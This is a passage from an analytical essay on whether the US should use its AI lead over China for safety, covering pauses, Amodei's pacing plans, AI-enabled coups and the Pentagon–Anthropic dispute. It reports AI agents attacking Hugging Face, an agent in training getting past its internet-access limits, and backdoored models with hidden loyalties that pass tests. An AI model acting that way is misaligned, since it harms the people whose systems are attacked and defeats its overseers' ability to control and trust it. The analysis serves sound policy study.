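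The gap between public release dates can understate or overstate the American lead. OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. But a lead averaged over many tests can be longer than the lead in one field. In ChinaTalk's view, China is closest in agentic coding, where an AI writes and runs software over many steps without help. An AI needs that skill to build its own successor or break into other people's computers, so the American lead may be shortest in the field where a pause would matter most.

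Bauschard objects to talk of a general "lead", since one country could have better models and the other better robots and factories. Price matters too. Kumari cites data suggesting that some Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks that one company tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. A president deciding on a six-month pause would need to know what China could do with its AI by the end of the pause, which average test scores don't predict well.

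A six-month pause would use up most of the US lead under either estimate. That lead is much closer to Aschenbrenner's two-month scenario than to his two-year one.

### What copying does to a pause

American officials already believe that China is shrinking the American lead by copying American models. In April 2026, the White House accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil these models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In February, Anthropic had described 16 million exchanges in which Chinese companies collected its models' answers. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign that was reported in September.

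Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other defences have cut the amount of data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. But when an AI agent edits files on a customer's computer, the customer can see each action, and a rival can train on those actions even without the reasoning.

A country also loses less of its lead by pausing if its rival relies on copying. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another. If the rider in front slows down, the one behind loses the shelter. Suppose American companies keep building new models but hold each one back for six extra months of testing. Chinese companies then have to learn from models that are six months older, so the true gap might not shrink.

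Limits on compute, or on using AI to do AI research, would shrink the American lead more because they slow American progress itself. ChinaTalk still expects the United States to keep some of its lead, because each step up in ability takes several times as much compute as the one before. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, and each of those four doublings is worth the same, then one doubling is worth a little over three months. Giving up half of its compute would shorten the United States' lead by about that much. This calculation is rough, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim by David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, that "every month counts".

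Delaying releases requires little sacrifice, but it leaves the most dangerous systems running inside the companies. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on an unreleased model, so a longer wait before its release would not have stopped them. A delay also would not help if spies could steal the unreleased model.

### Are American developers more careful?

Spending the lead on safety is riskier if the country that catches up is careless. Amodei thinks China would be, and in a passage Bauschard quotes, he predicts that Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing".

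The best-known evidence comes from a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also says that as of 2025 only three of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Chinese companies also often release open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

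The Center belongs to one of the competing governments, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but neither interest is likely to explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%. The figures show how well companies prevent misuse, but a model that refuses to help a terrorist could still be misaligned, and a developer that publishes its tests may not act on them.

Chinese regulation is stricter in at least one respect. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden political content, so passing it is weak evidence that a model is safe in other ways. But the requirement gives Chinese officials a way to stop a launch. In November 2026, Amodei was still proposing that the United States create a power to block dangerous models, according to Hot Air's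 *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

The American record is also worse than "carefully preventing" suggests. Amodei himself says that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he blames Anthropic's incidents partly on imperfect filtering of faulty training environments. American companies probably do more than Chinese ones to prevent misuse, but it is unknown whether they are better at keeping control of their own systems.

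### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This applies Aschenbrenner's reasoning to a company, but an American company's closest competitor is usually another American company. If OpenAI were a month behind Anthropic and China eight months behind both, Anthropic would have a reason to keep going even though the United States had enough of a lead over China to pause.

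OpenAI did stop some of its work on two occasions. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it announced that it had halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got past the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters.

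Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. To improve security and alignment, it had put off the pretraining stage of its next model, when the model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead.

These decisions are evidence that companies will give up some time for safety even with rivals close behind. They are weaker evidence for the healthy-lead reply, which predicts that a developer will be cautious because it is far ahead. OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, and nothing suggests it would have carried on if China had been closer. The pauses were also short compared with the six months Aschenbrenner had in mind.

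### Slowing down by no more than the lead

Amodei proposed something longer in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet.

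He thinks the pause people called for in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. Studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these dangers directly. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability.

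His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company lets independent evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei says that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects could pull ahead. That is hard to reconcile with his hope for an extra year or two, because the lead is only about seven to nine months. Each extra month shortens the lead by a month, however the companies spread the slowdown. Suppose a dangerous capability is a year away at full speed. If American companies halve their speed, they will reach it in two years and gain a year for safety research, but a Chinese project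 that doesn't slow down will also gain a year on them.

Amodei would widen the lead with tighter chip controls and better protection against theft. Kumari reports that he believes these measures could do so over the next three to five years, which may be too late for a danger he expects within a year. The cyclist argument supports his case better, because if Chinese companies slow down when American ones do, each month of caution shortens the lead by less than a month.

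An agreement with China would help too. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes Amodei's options, which range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. In between is a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, which he compares to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. The article objects that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

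The same article applies the race model of Roussel and colleagues to Amodei's plan. In that model, a weaker state sprinting past a paused leader stops when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but taking away its chips doesn't stop it. If the model is right, telling Beijing about accidents like the Hugging Face attack could do more to support a pause than export controls. The two governments have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

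### Who can decide to slow down?

The healthy-lead reply, like the race models, treats the United States as one actor. But in 2026 several companies held the lead, and none of them could decide on the others' behalf to use it for safety.

Infobae points out that the only step Anthropic took alone was to let in evaluators, which lets others watch what it does but doesn't slow it down. A joint slowdown would need an exemption from antitrust law, which stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Altman said he agreed with Amodei, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and the heads of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also endorsed Amodei's essay. But only the government had the authority to make all the companies slow down together, and President Trump refused.

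Amodei wants a law covering every leading American company, including those that won't cooperate voluntarily. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five principles for such a law, including mandatory testing and a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without humans in the process. Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

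Critics suspect Amodei's motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect Anthropic from new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Both have a point about Anthropic's interests. But if companies can't be trusted to set their own pace, that is a reason to pass a law, provided that officials write it and it applies equally to Anthropic.

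The person in charge also has to recognise when to stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. A developer whose safety methods have worked so far may not learn that they have failed until a system escapes.

Evaluators inside the companies are meant to notice sooner. Amodei promised them desks, badges and the right to publish findings without Anthropic's editorial control, and he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. But thezvi reports that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they were promised, partly to protect intellectual property. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion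 over five years. Unlike a bank supervisor, who works for the government, Accenture could lose a valuable customer by recommending a long delay.

### How long would safety take?

If researchers can make superintelligence safe with an extra year or two, then a seven-month lead, tighter controls and a slower China might together provide enough time. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026), who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Nobody has shown how long it would take, since nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence.

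A much longer lead carries its own risk, because it could give a losing rival more reason to attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

Lifland would therefore pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown in both countries. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down. His fallback is close to Amodei's plan, but he would use the lead to slow down before knowing whether China would agree to anything.

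## Would a democracy that won stay democratic?

A country could build superintelligence first, keep it under control and still lose its democracy, because the people who command the AI could use it against their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman base this objection on the decisive advantage that supporters of racing already expect from superintelligence. Anything that could overpower nuclear-armed states could also overpower Congress, the courts and fifty state governments. Whoever held it, whether a company, a project leader or one part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed.

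Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia. But they doubt that the United States would stay democratic, and they think racing makes that less likely. Legislators and courts need time to work out who may give the AI orders, and voters can't object to a project they haven't heard of. The Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president, though he had been vice president for almost three months. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects the speed of AI progress to be a problem even without secrecy. In ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, he warns that AI might compress decades of technological development into a few years, too fast for democratic institutions to govern.

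The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it kept holding elections. But a president can't use an atomic bomb to read people's letters or arrest a senator. He needs people for that, and AI could do their work. So the danger at home comes less from the AI's ability to defeat foreign armies than from its ability to replace police officers, soldiers and clerks. That danger also depends on how few people control the AI. If a court and a committee of Congress had to approve its use, one person couldn't simply use it against the country.

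### Why would-be rulers have needed other people

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Some legislators climbed fences to get in, and less than three hours after the declaration, the 190 legislators present voted unanimously to end martial law. Military commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag the legislators out.

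Refusal has saved other democracies too. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop Algeria from becoming independent. Conscripts heard President de Gaulle's appeal on transistor radios, many refused to cooperate with the plotters, and the revolt collapsed within days. Civilian officials can also refuse, as Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, did in January 2021 when President Trump asked him to "find" 11,780 votes, enough to reverse the state's election result.

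These refusals work partly because nobody knows in advance who will obey. A colonel who suspects that other colonels will stay in their barracks has good reason to stay in his own. An army of machines that all run the same software would remove that uncertainty.

Human soldiers don't reliably prevent coups, though. In Chile in 1973, they followed their generals and overthrew an elected president. An automated army that reliably refused unlawful orders would be safer than Chile's was. So automation could make coups easier or harder, depending on whose orders the machines follow.

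### Three ways to take power with AI

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group might exploit this in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They identify three dangers.

One threat to democracy is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A president could order the armed forces to buy systems that obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers are supposed to. But soldiers also swear to defend the constitution, and they can recognise an order that violates it. If the new systems have no such limit, the president will need nobody's agreement once enough of them are in service. He could do the same to the civil service by replacing officials with loyal AI.

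AI could also have hidden loyalties. Someone at a company might train a model to behave normally in every test while secretly serving that person. Government departments and the armed forces would then install it. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a model could pass its loyalty on to later models without any human taking part.

Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that part of this is already possible. They trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A trigger that changes how a model writes code is much simpler than loyalty to a person, but the experiment is good evidence that passing ordinary tests doesn't rule out a hidden purpose.

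The third danger is exclusive access. A few people might control AI that is far more capable than anyone else's, and use millions of copies of it to plan a coup, break into computers and design weapons. They wouldn't need to corrupt any system the government uses. American companies already use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and if progress became very fast, being months ahead could be an enormous advantage.

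A plotter could combine the three. For example, the head of a company might use exclusive access to plan a coup and hidden loyalties to disable the army. A sitting president might also seize power without military force, by using superior AI to win elections unfairly, find grounds to prosecute his opponents and gradually expand his emergency powers.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* added that such a coup would also make it easier for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems with weapons and couldn't easily use other people to supervise them.

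### The slower route

Democracy could also decline without a plot. In his 2021 essay "Is Democracy a Fad?", Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, points out that democracy was rare until the last two centuries, when it became common as countries industrialised. If industrial economies made democracy possible by making ordinary people valuable to their governments, automation could weaken democracy by making them less valuable. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* gives a similar account, in which industrial nations needed educated and informed citizens to stay competitive.

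Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Workers can strike, and in Germany in 1920 a general strike and uncooperative civil servants ended the Kapp coup in a few days. Income and payroll taxes on individuals supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, so the government has a strong interest in people having jobs. If AI did most of the work, a strike by people whose work was not needed would achieve nothing, and the government could collect its money from a few companies and would lose less by neglecting everyone else.

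Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that companies and governments could each replace people with AI simply to save money, until few institutions depended on humans. The same year, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compared the effect to the "resource curse", in which rulers whose money comes from oil have little reason to invest in their people.

Oil states are also the best evidence that this isn't inevitable. Norway was a stable democracy when companies found large oil fields off its coast in 1969. It has remained one, and it saves much of the oil money in a public fund. The Gulf monarchies were already autocratic, and oil helped them stay that way. New wealth seems to have strengthened whatever government a country already had, which is some reason to expect a democratic winner to stay democratic. But Norway still needs its people to work, so it is only a partial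 precedent for an economy that doesn't need workers.

The political influence of retired people is another reason for hope. Most no longer work, but governments still take great care to please them because they vote. Citizens without jobs might keep their influence in the same way, as long as officials respect election results. The slow route becomes most dangerous when the government no longer needs soldiers either, because then nobody can force it to respect those results.

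### Can divided powers hold a superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner's hope that Americans can rely on the framers of their constitution has some basis. The framers divided power among Congress, the president and the courts, and the institutions they created have survived a civil war and two world wars and kept nuclear weapons under civilian control for eighty years.

Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh considered whether the same design could restrain a superintelligence in "Bounding Power ~ ∞", a 2024 article in *Isonomia Quarterly*. Katzke and Futerman draw on it for the most pessimistic part of their own argument. Republics have kept rulers in check by ensuring that no part of the state can dominate the others. If one part commands a superintelligence, that balance is gone, and it is hard to see what could restore it. Katzke and Futerman write that the best result might then be "enlightened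 despotism", in which a well-meaning ruler treats people kindly but nobody can make him do so. The constitution was meant to keep people from having to depend on a ruler's goodwill in this way.

Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, finds that the older theories of government all assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. A legislator can question a general because she can follow his answer, or hire somebody who can. Rost proposes six standards for an authority far more capable than its subjects, including whether they can hold it accountable and correct its mistakes. A superintelligence could fail both of these even if it told the truth, because its overseers might be unable to tell whether it had.

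One possible answer is to give Congress and the courts their own AI. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher argues that new laws alone couldn't restrain a president with superintelligence, and that the country would also have to use AI for oversight and enforcement. If the other branches had systems as good as the president's, they could check his orders as fast as he gave them, and the constitution's design would work much as before.

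But this requires several institutions to have comparable AI, and a race makes that less likely, because a government trying to win as quickly as possible will want to put its chips and researchers into one project. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) rejects that strategy on competitive grounds too. It argues that concentrating power does an autocracy no harm at home, so the United States can't beat China at centralisation and would do better to keep control of AI spread out. That is reasonable if a long contest lies ahead, but if a few months' lead decided everything, as Aschenbrenner thinks it might, the United States could lose the race by spreading out the work.

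Many people can share control of a single AI system. American nuclear crews already follow a rule that no one can launch a missile alone. A government could likewise require officials from different branches to approve any use of a superintelligence inside the country. The rule would work only if the officials understood what they were approving, and if nobody could build a copy that worked without their approval.

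### Amodei's suspects and his safeguards

Amodei has written more about the danger at home than most supporters of a democratic lead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei ranks the groups that he thinks might use AI to seize or entrench power:

1. the Chinese Communist Party;
2. democracies with competitive AI industries;
3. other undemocratic countries with large data centres;
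4. AI companies.

He compares the democracies' AI to an immune system, which the body needs to fight disease but which can also attack the body itself. He argues that the ordinary safeguards against using the army or the spy agencies on a country's own people are weaker when so few people are needed to operate the tools. His main fear about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button".

The ranking makes sense as a list of who already has the most power, with companies last because they lack a state's legitimacy and its police. It is less convincing as a guide to the dangers that Davidson and his co-authors describe, since a company is best placed to give a model hidden loyalties and is the first to have exclusive access to it.

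Amodei considers it always illegitimate for a democracy to use mass surveillance or mass propaganda against its own people. He is more flexible about autonomous weapons and AI-made strategy, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which followed in June, he turned these views into specific proposals.

**Off switches controlled by courts.** Amodei wants judges and legislators, as well as commanders, to oversee autonomous weapons and the systems that direct them. A legal panel or a court might be able to shut the weapons down, or developers might train them to seek legitimate oversight. These safeguards are meant for AI that is loyal to one leader, and they could work if engineers built them in before anyone needed them. But courts might not act in time. South Korea's legislators had almost three hours to overturn martial law because the soldiers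 hesitated, and machines wouldn't. A judge who learned of a coup the next morning would be too late, and a president who controlled software updates might remove the switch first. Training AI systems to refuse unlawful orders would avoid the delay, but someone would have to decide which interpretation of the law they learn.

Amodei would apply a **ban on using autonomous weapons at home** to the police as well as the army. The ban's great advantage is that people would notice a violation, since armed drones over Chicago would be hard to hide. But it wouldn't limit how many drones the armed forces kept for foreign wars, and a president could use those against Americans overnight. The ban would protect people better alongside the off switch, or if drones stationed near cities needed a second key.

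**Limits on bulk data.** US government agencies can buy data that Americans have given to private companies and analyse it without a warrant. AI makes such data far more useful. Amodei also thinks the constitution might permit the government to record every public conversation, which was pointless when nobody could listen to them all. A law closing these gaps would make it harder to compile a list of a president's critics legally, though it wouldn't stop a small group from hacking into the data. The law would be worth having even if nobody ever built superintelligence.

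**A right to equally good AI.** Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have the right to use AI at least as capable as the government's. This would partly counter exclusive access, because newspapers and political opponents could defend themselves on equal terms. It would do nothing about capabilities that the government or a company keeps secret, and it would help only those facing such action.

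Hidden loyalties get the least attention. Amodei's proposed law would require independent tests for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, but it doesn't list loyalty to a particular person. Tests for loss of control might catch some cases, but an inspector looking for an AI that disobeys its developer could miss one that is secretly loyal to him. Amodei also wants more separation of powers inside companies, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Davidson and his co-authors favour audits of how developers trained a model. A government could also buy AI from several suppliers so that one dishonest company couldn't compromise all its systems, but it would lose the efficiency of a single national project.

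To guard against the slow route, Amodei proposes income support and perhaps accounts that give every citizen a share of the country's capital. Capital would protect people's influence better than a monthly payment, because a government that can stop the payment has power over those who need it, while shareholders have some income of their own. But shareholders rely on the courts to enforce their rights, so this safeguard also depends on the others.

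### What happened when a company said no

Amodei's limits were tested in practice in 2026. According to Anthropic, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September 2025 it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

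Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept the department's terms. Amodei refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally designated Claude a "significant supply chain risk" on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, normally reserves that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The department still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks failed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

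The Pentagon has a serious argument, since voters elect the president who commands the armed forces and did not elect Amodei. A democracy should also worry about a company that can decide which lawful operations the army may carry out. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC in November that suppliers can't use a model for weapons work if its maker forbids it. The restrictions he described, which included limits on battlefield management and weapons development, were much wider than the two in Anthropic's account, so the parties still disagree about what Anthropic refused.

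Anthropic can answer that a promise to obey the law still permits a great deal of surveillance if the law allows agencies to buy and analyse Americans' data in bulk. The executive also decides first what is lawful, often in secret. But the dispute doesn't show that the department planned to spy on Americans, because an agency may object to a supplier's veto without intending to do what the supplier forbids.

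Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged his decisions in two courts, which ruled differently. In California in August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the broader designation and found that the government had violated the company's free speech rights. She wrote that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

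On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington judges also excused the department for skipping steps legally required before the designation, reasoning that those steps wouldn't have changed the outcome.

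For the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on the company's conduct, not its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law didn't cover a contractor that was honest and open about enforcing its own restrictions.

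On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work and its contractors' work, the California injunction blocks the broader designation, and other federal agencies may still use Anthropic's products.

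This is discouraging for anyone relying on companies to restrain a government. Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of some uses, but the Pentagon can look for a more willing supplier. The appeals court's reasoning may also matter for AI that refuses unlawful orders. If the executive may exclude a model because its training could make it refuse tasks the executive considers authorised, a president could insist on buying only obedient AI. Congress could change that by requiring military AI to obey the law, since the judges were interpreting a statute, not the constitution.

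The courts did better. A company publicly defied the defence secretary, won one case, stayed in business and sold shares to the public in November. A Chinese company that refused its government's demand for surveillance tools would have no comparable chance of beating the Communist Party in court. But this was a dispute over contracts in which the government obeyed the courts' orders, and both rulings came more than five months after the designations. A coup carried out with AI might be over in a day, and its leaders would not intend to obey a judge.

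### How healthy is American democracy?

Amodei writes that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding, without naming any. Freedom House tries to measure such erosion. Its analysts give each country up to four points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, for a maximum of 100. The United States fell from 94 in 2010 to 83 in 2020, though Freedom House still rated it "free". The decline began before Trump's first term and continued through it.

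V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks several experts on each country hundreds of questions and uses a statistical model to adjust for some experts being stricter than others. Its Liberal Democracy Index combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and the limits that courts and legislators place on the executive. Those limits matter most here because a president who wants to use AI against his opponents has to overcome them first.

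Both methods depend on judgement, so some political scientists distrust them. Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared such ratings with facts that need less interpretation, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggest experts may have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers reply that modern leaders often weaken democracy in ways that simple counts miss, for example by pressuring judges while still holding elections. Critics have also accused Freedom House of favouring American allies, since much of its money long came from the US government.

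A falling score is a reason to worry about how the United States would handle superintelligence, but a high score would be less reassuring than it looks, because the experts are rating institutions made of people. A country could have honest judges and a free press right up until someone activated a hidden loyalty in its army's AI systems.

### Better odds, even if they are poor

A democracy that wins still has advantages in staying democratic. The United States has a legal opposition, independent newspapers, state governors with their own National Guard troops and about 18,000 police agencies. Anyone plotting to seize power would have to overcome or deceive many of them. Citizens can also demand an off switch or a limit on surveillance before the AI arrives, whereas the Chinese Communist Party has little reason to build tools for restraining itself. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported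 in 1997 that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Those rich democracies had economies that depended on their people, so the pattern may not hold if AI ends that dependence, but rich autocracies offer even less reassurance.

The winner's regime probably matters even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the danger. Suppose a winning democracy had a 35% chance of staying free and a winning autocracy had a 5% chance of becoming free. The democracy would be a much better winner, even though it would lose its freedom about two times in three.

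The odds that a winning democracy stays free depend on how it wins. Leave aside loss of control, and suppose that with restraint the democracy has a 50% chance of being first and, if it wins, a 60% chance of staying free. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of a free country ending up with superintelligence if the autocracy wins. The total chance of that outcome is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 33%. If racing raises the democracy's chance of being first to 80%, but speed and secrecy cut its chance of staying free to 35%, the total falls slightly to 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 29%. On these invented numbers, racing helps only if a winning democracy keeps at least about a 39% chance of staying free. Even someone who cares only about defeating autocracy therefore has a reason to put the safeguards in place before racing.

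## Does an AI system carry the values of the state where it was built?

If a Chinese company built the most powerful AI, the Communist Party could use it for repression, and the AI itself might favour one-party rule. Anthropic argues that the political system in which companies build the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for using it. That could happen even if the AI had no political views, because its owner could tell it what to do. Whether the AI has its own values matters most when it gets a new owner or when its owner orders it to do something terrible.

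### One order, given to different AIs

Suppose an interior minister tells an AI to search camera footage, phone records and private messages, and to list everyone who attended yesterday's protest.

An obedient AI makes the list unless someone can stop the minister. The regime of the state that uses the AI therefore determines the outcome. If police in Nairobi used an obedient model, Kenya's courts would matter a great deal, and it would make no difference whether the model had been trained in Beijing or San Francisco.

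An AI with values of its own might behave the same way everywhere. Asked for a list of protesters by a minister in a democracy and a minister in an autocracy, it would refuse both if it cares about the right to protest, or help both if it has learned to see protests as a threat to social order. Regime type then matters earlier, when the developer trains the AI, because a government that wants such lists has little reason to allow a model that won't make them.

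A misaligned AI pursues goals that neither minister chose. It might make an accurate list to seem useful, or a false one if that serves its goals better. A democracy might find out sooner, but that won't help much if humans have lost control of the AI.

| The AI | Under a democracy | Under an autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys its operator | Makes the list, unless a court or legislature stops the minister | Makes the list |
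| Values the right to protest | Refuses | Refuses |
| Values the ruling party's idea of order | Makes the list, perhaps before anyone asks | Makes the list, perhaps before anyone asks |
| Pursues goals nobody intended | Does whatever serves those goals | Does whatever serves those goals |

Today's models are mixtures. They follow most instructions, refuse some, and occasionally do things that nobody wanted.

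### How politics gets into a model

A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text and picks up the associations in it. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) compared software trained on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that operates under Chinese censorship, with software trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia. One test headline reported that Tsai Ing-wen, Taiwan's president from 2016 to 2024, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The software trained on Wikipedia classed the headline as positive, as human readers did, while the software trained on Baidu Baike classed it as negative.

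A government that controls much of what people write in a language can influence foreign models too. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, although their American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, do not answer to a Chinese regulator.

Developers next train the model on judgements of its answers. People pick the better of two answers, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the ones they pick. The developer tells these people what counts as better, so its opinions and its government's requirements can enter at this stage. Some developers also have another AI judge answers against a written set of principles, in place of many of the human judges.

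A company can also put a filter between the model and its users. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, report that Baidu's Ernie Bot responded to some questions by suggesting a new topic and erasing the conversation. Someone who downloads a model and runs it elsewhere avoids any filter on the company's website but still gets whatever the model learned in training.

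### What Chinese and American rules require

China's rules apply at all of these stages. The Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require AI to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must make sure their training data is lawful, screen out illegal content, and retrain models that produce it. By November 2025, 611 AI services had completed the registration required before a public launch, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

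Pan and Xu report that the regulator's teams also audit models afterwards, checking how they answer politically sensitive questions, and that a 2025 campaign led the company BaiChuan to stop using "questionable data sources". Another company, 360, improved its software for blocking political and pornographic content.

The United States has a much narrower rule. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that developers shouldn't build into their models, and criticizes an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. A company can meet part of the requirement by disclosing the instructions it gives its model. If the company breaks its contract, the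 government can make it pay to replace the model.

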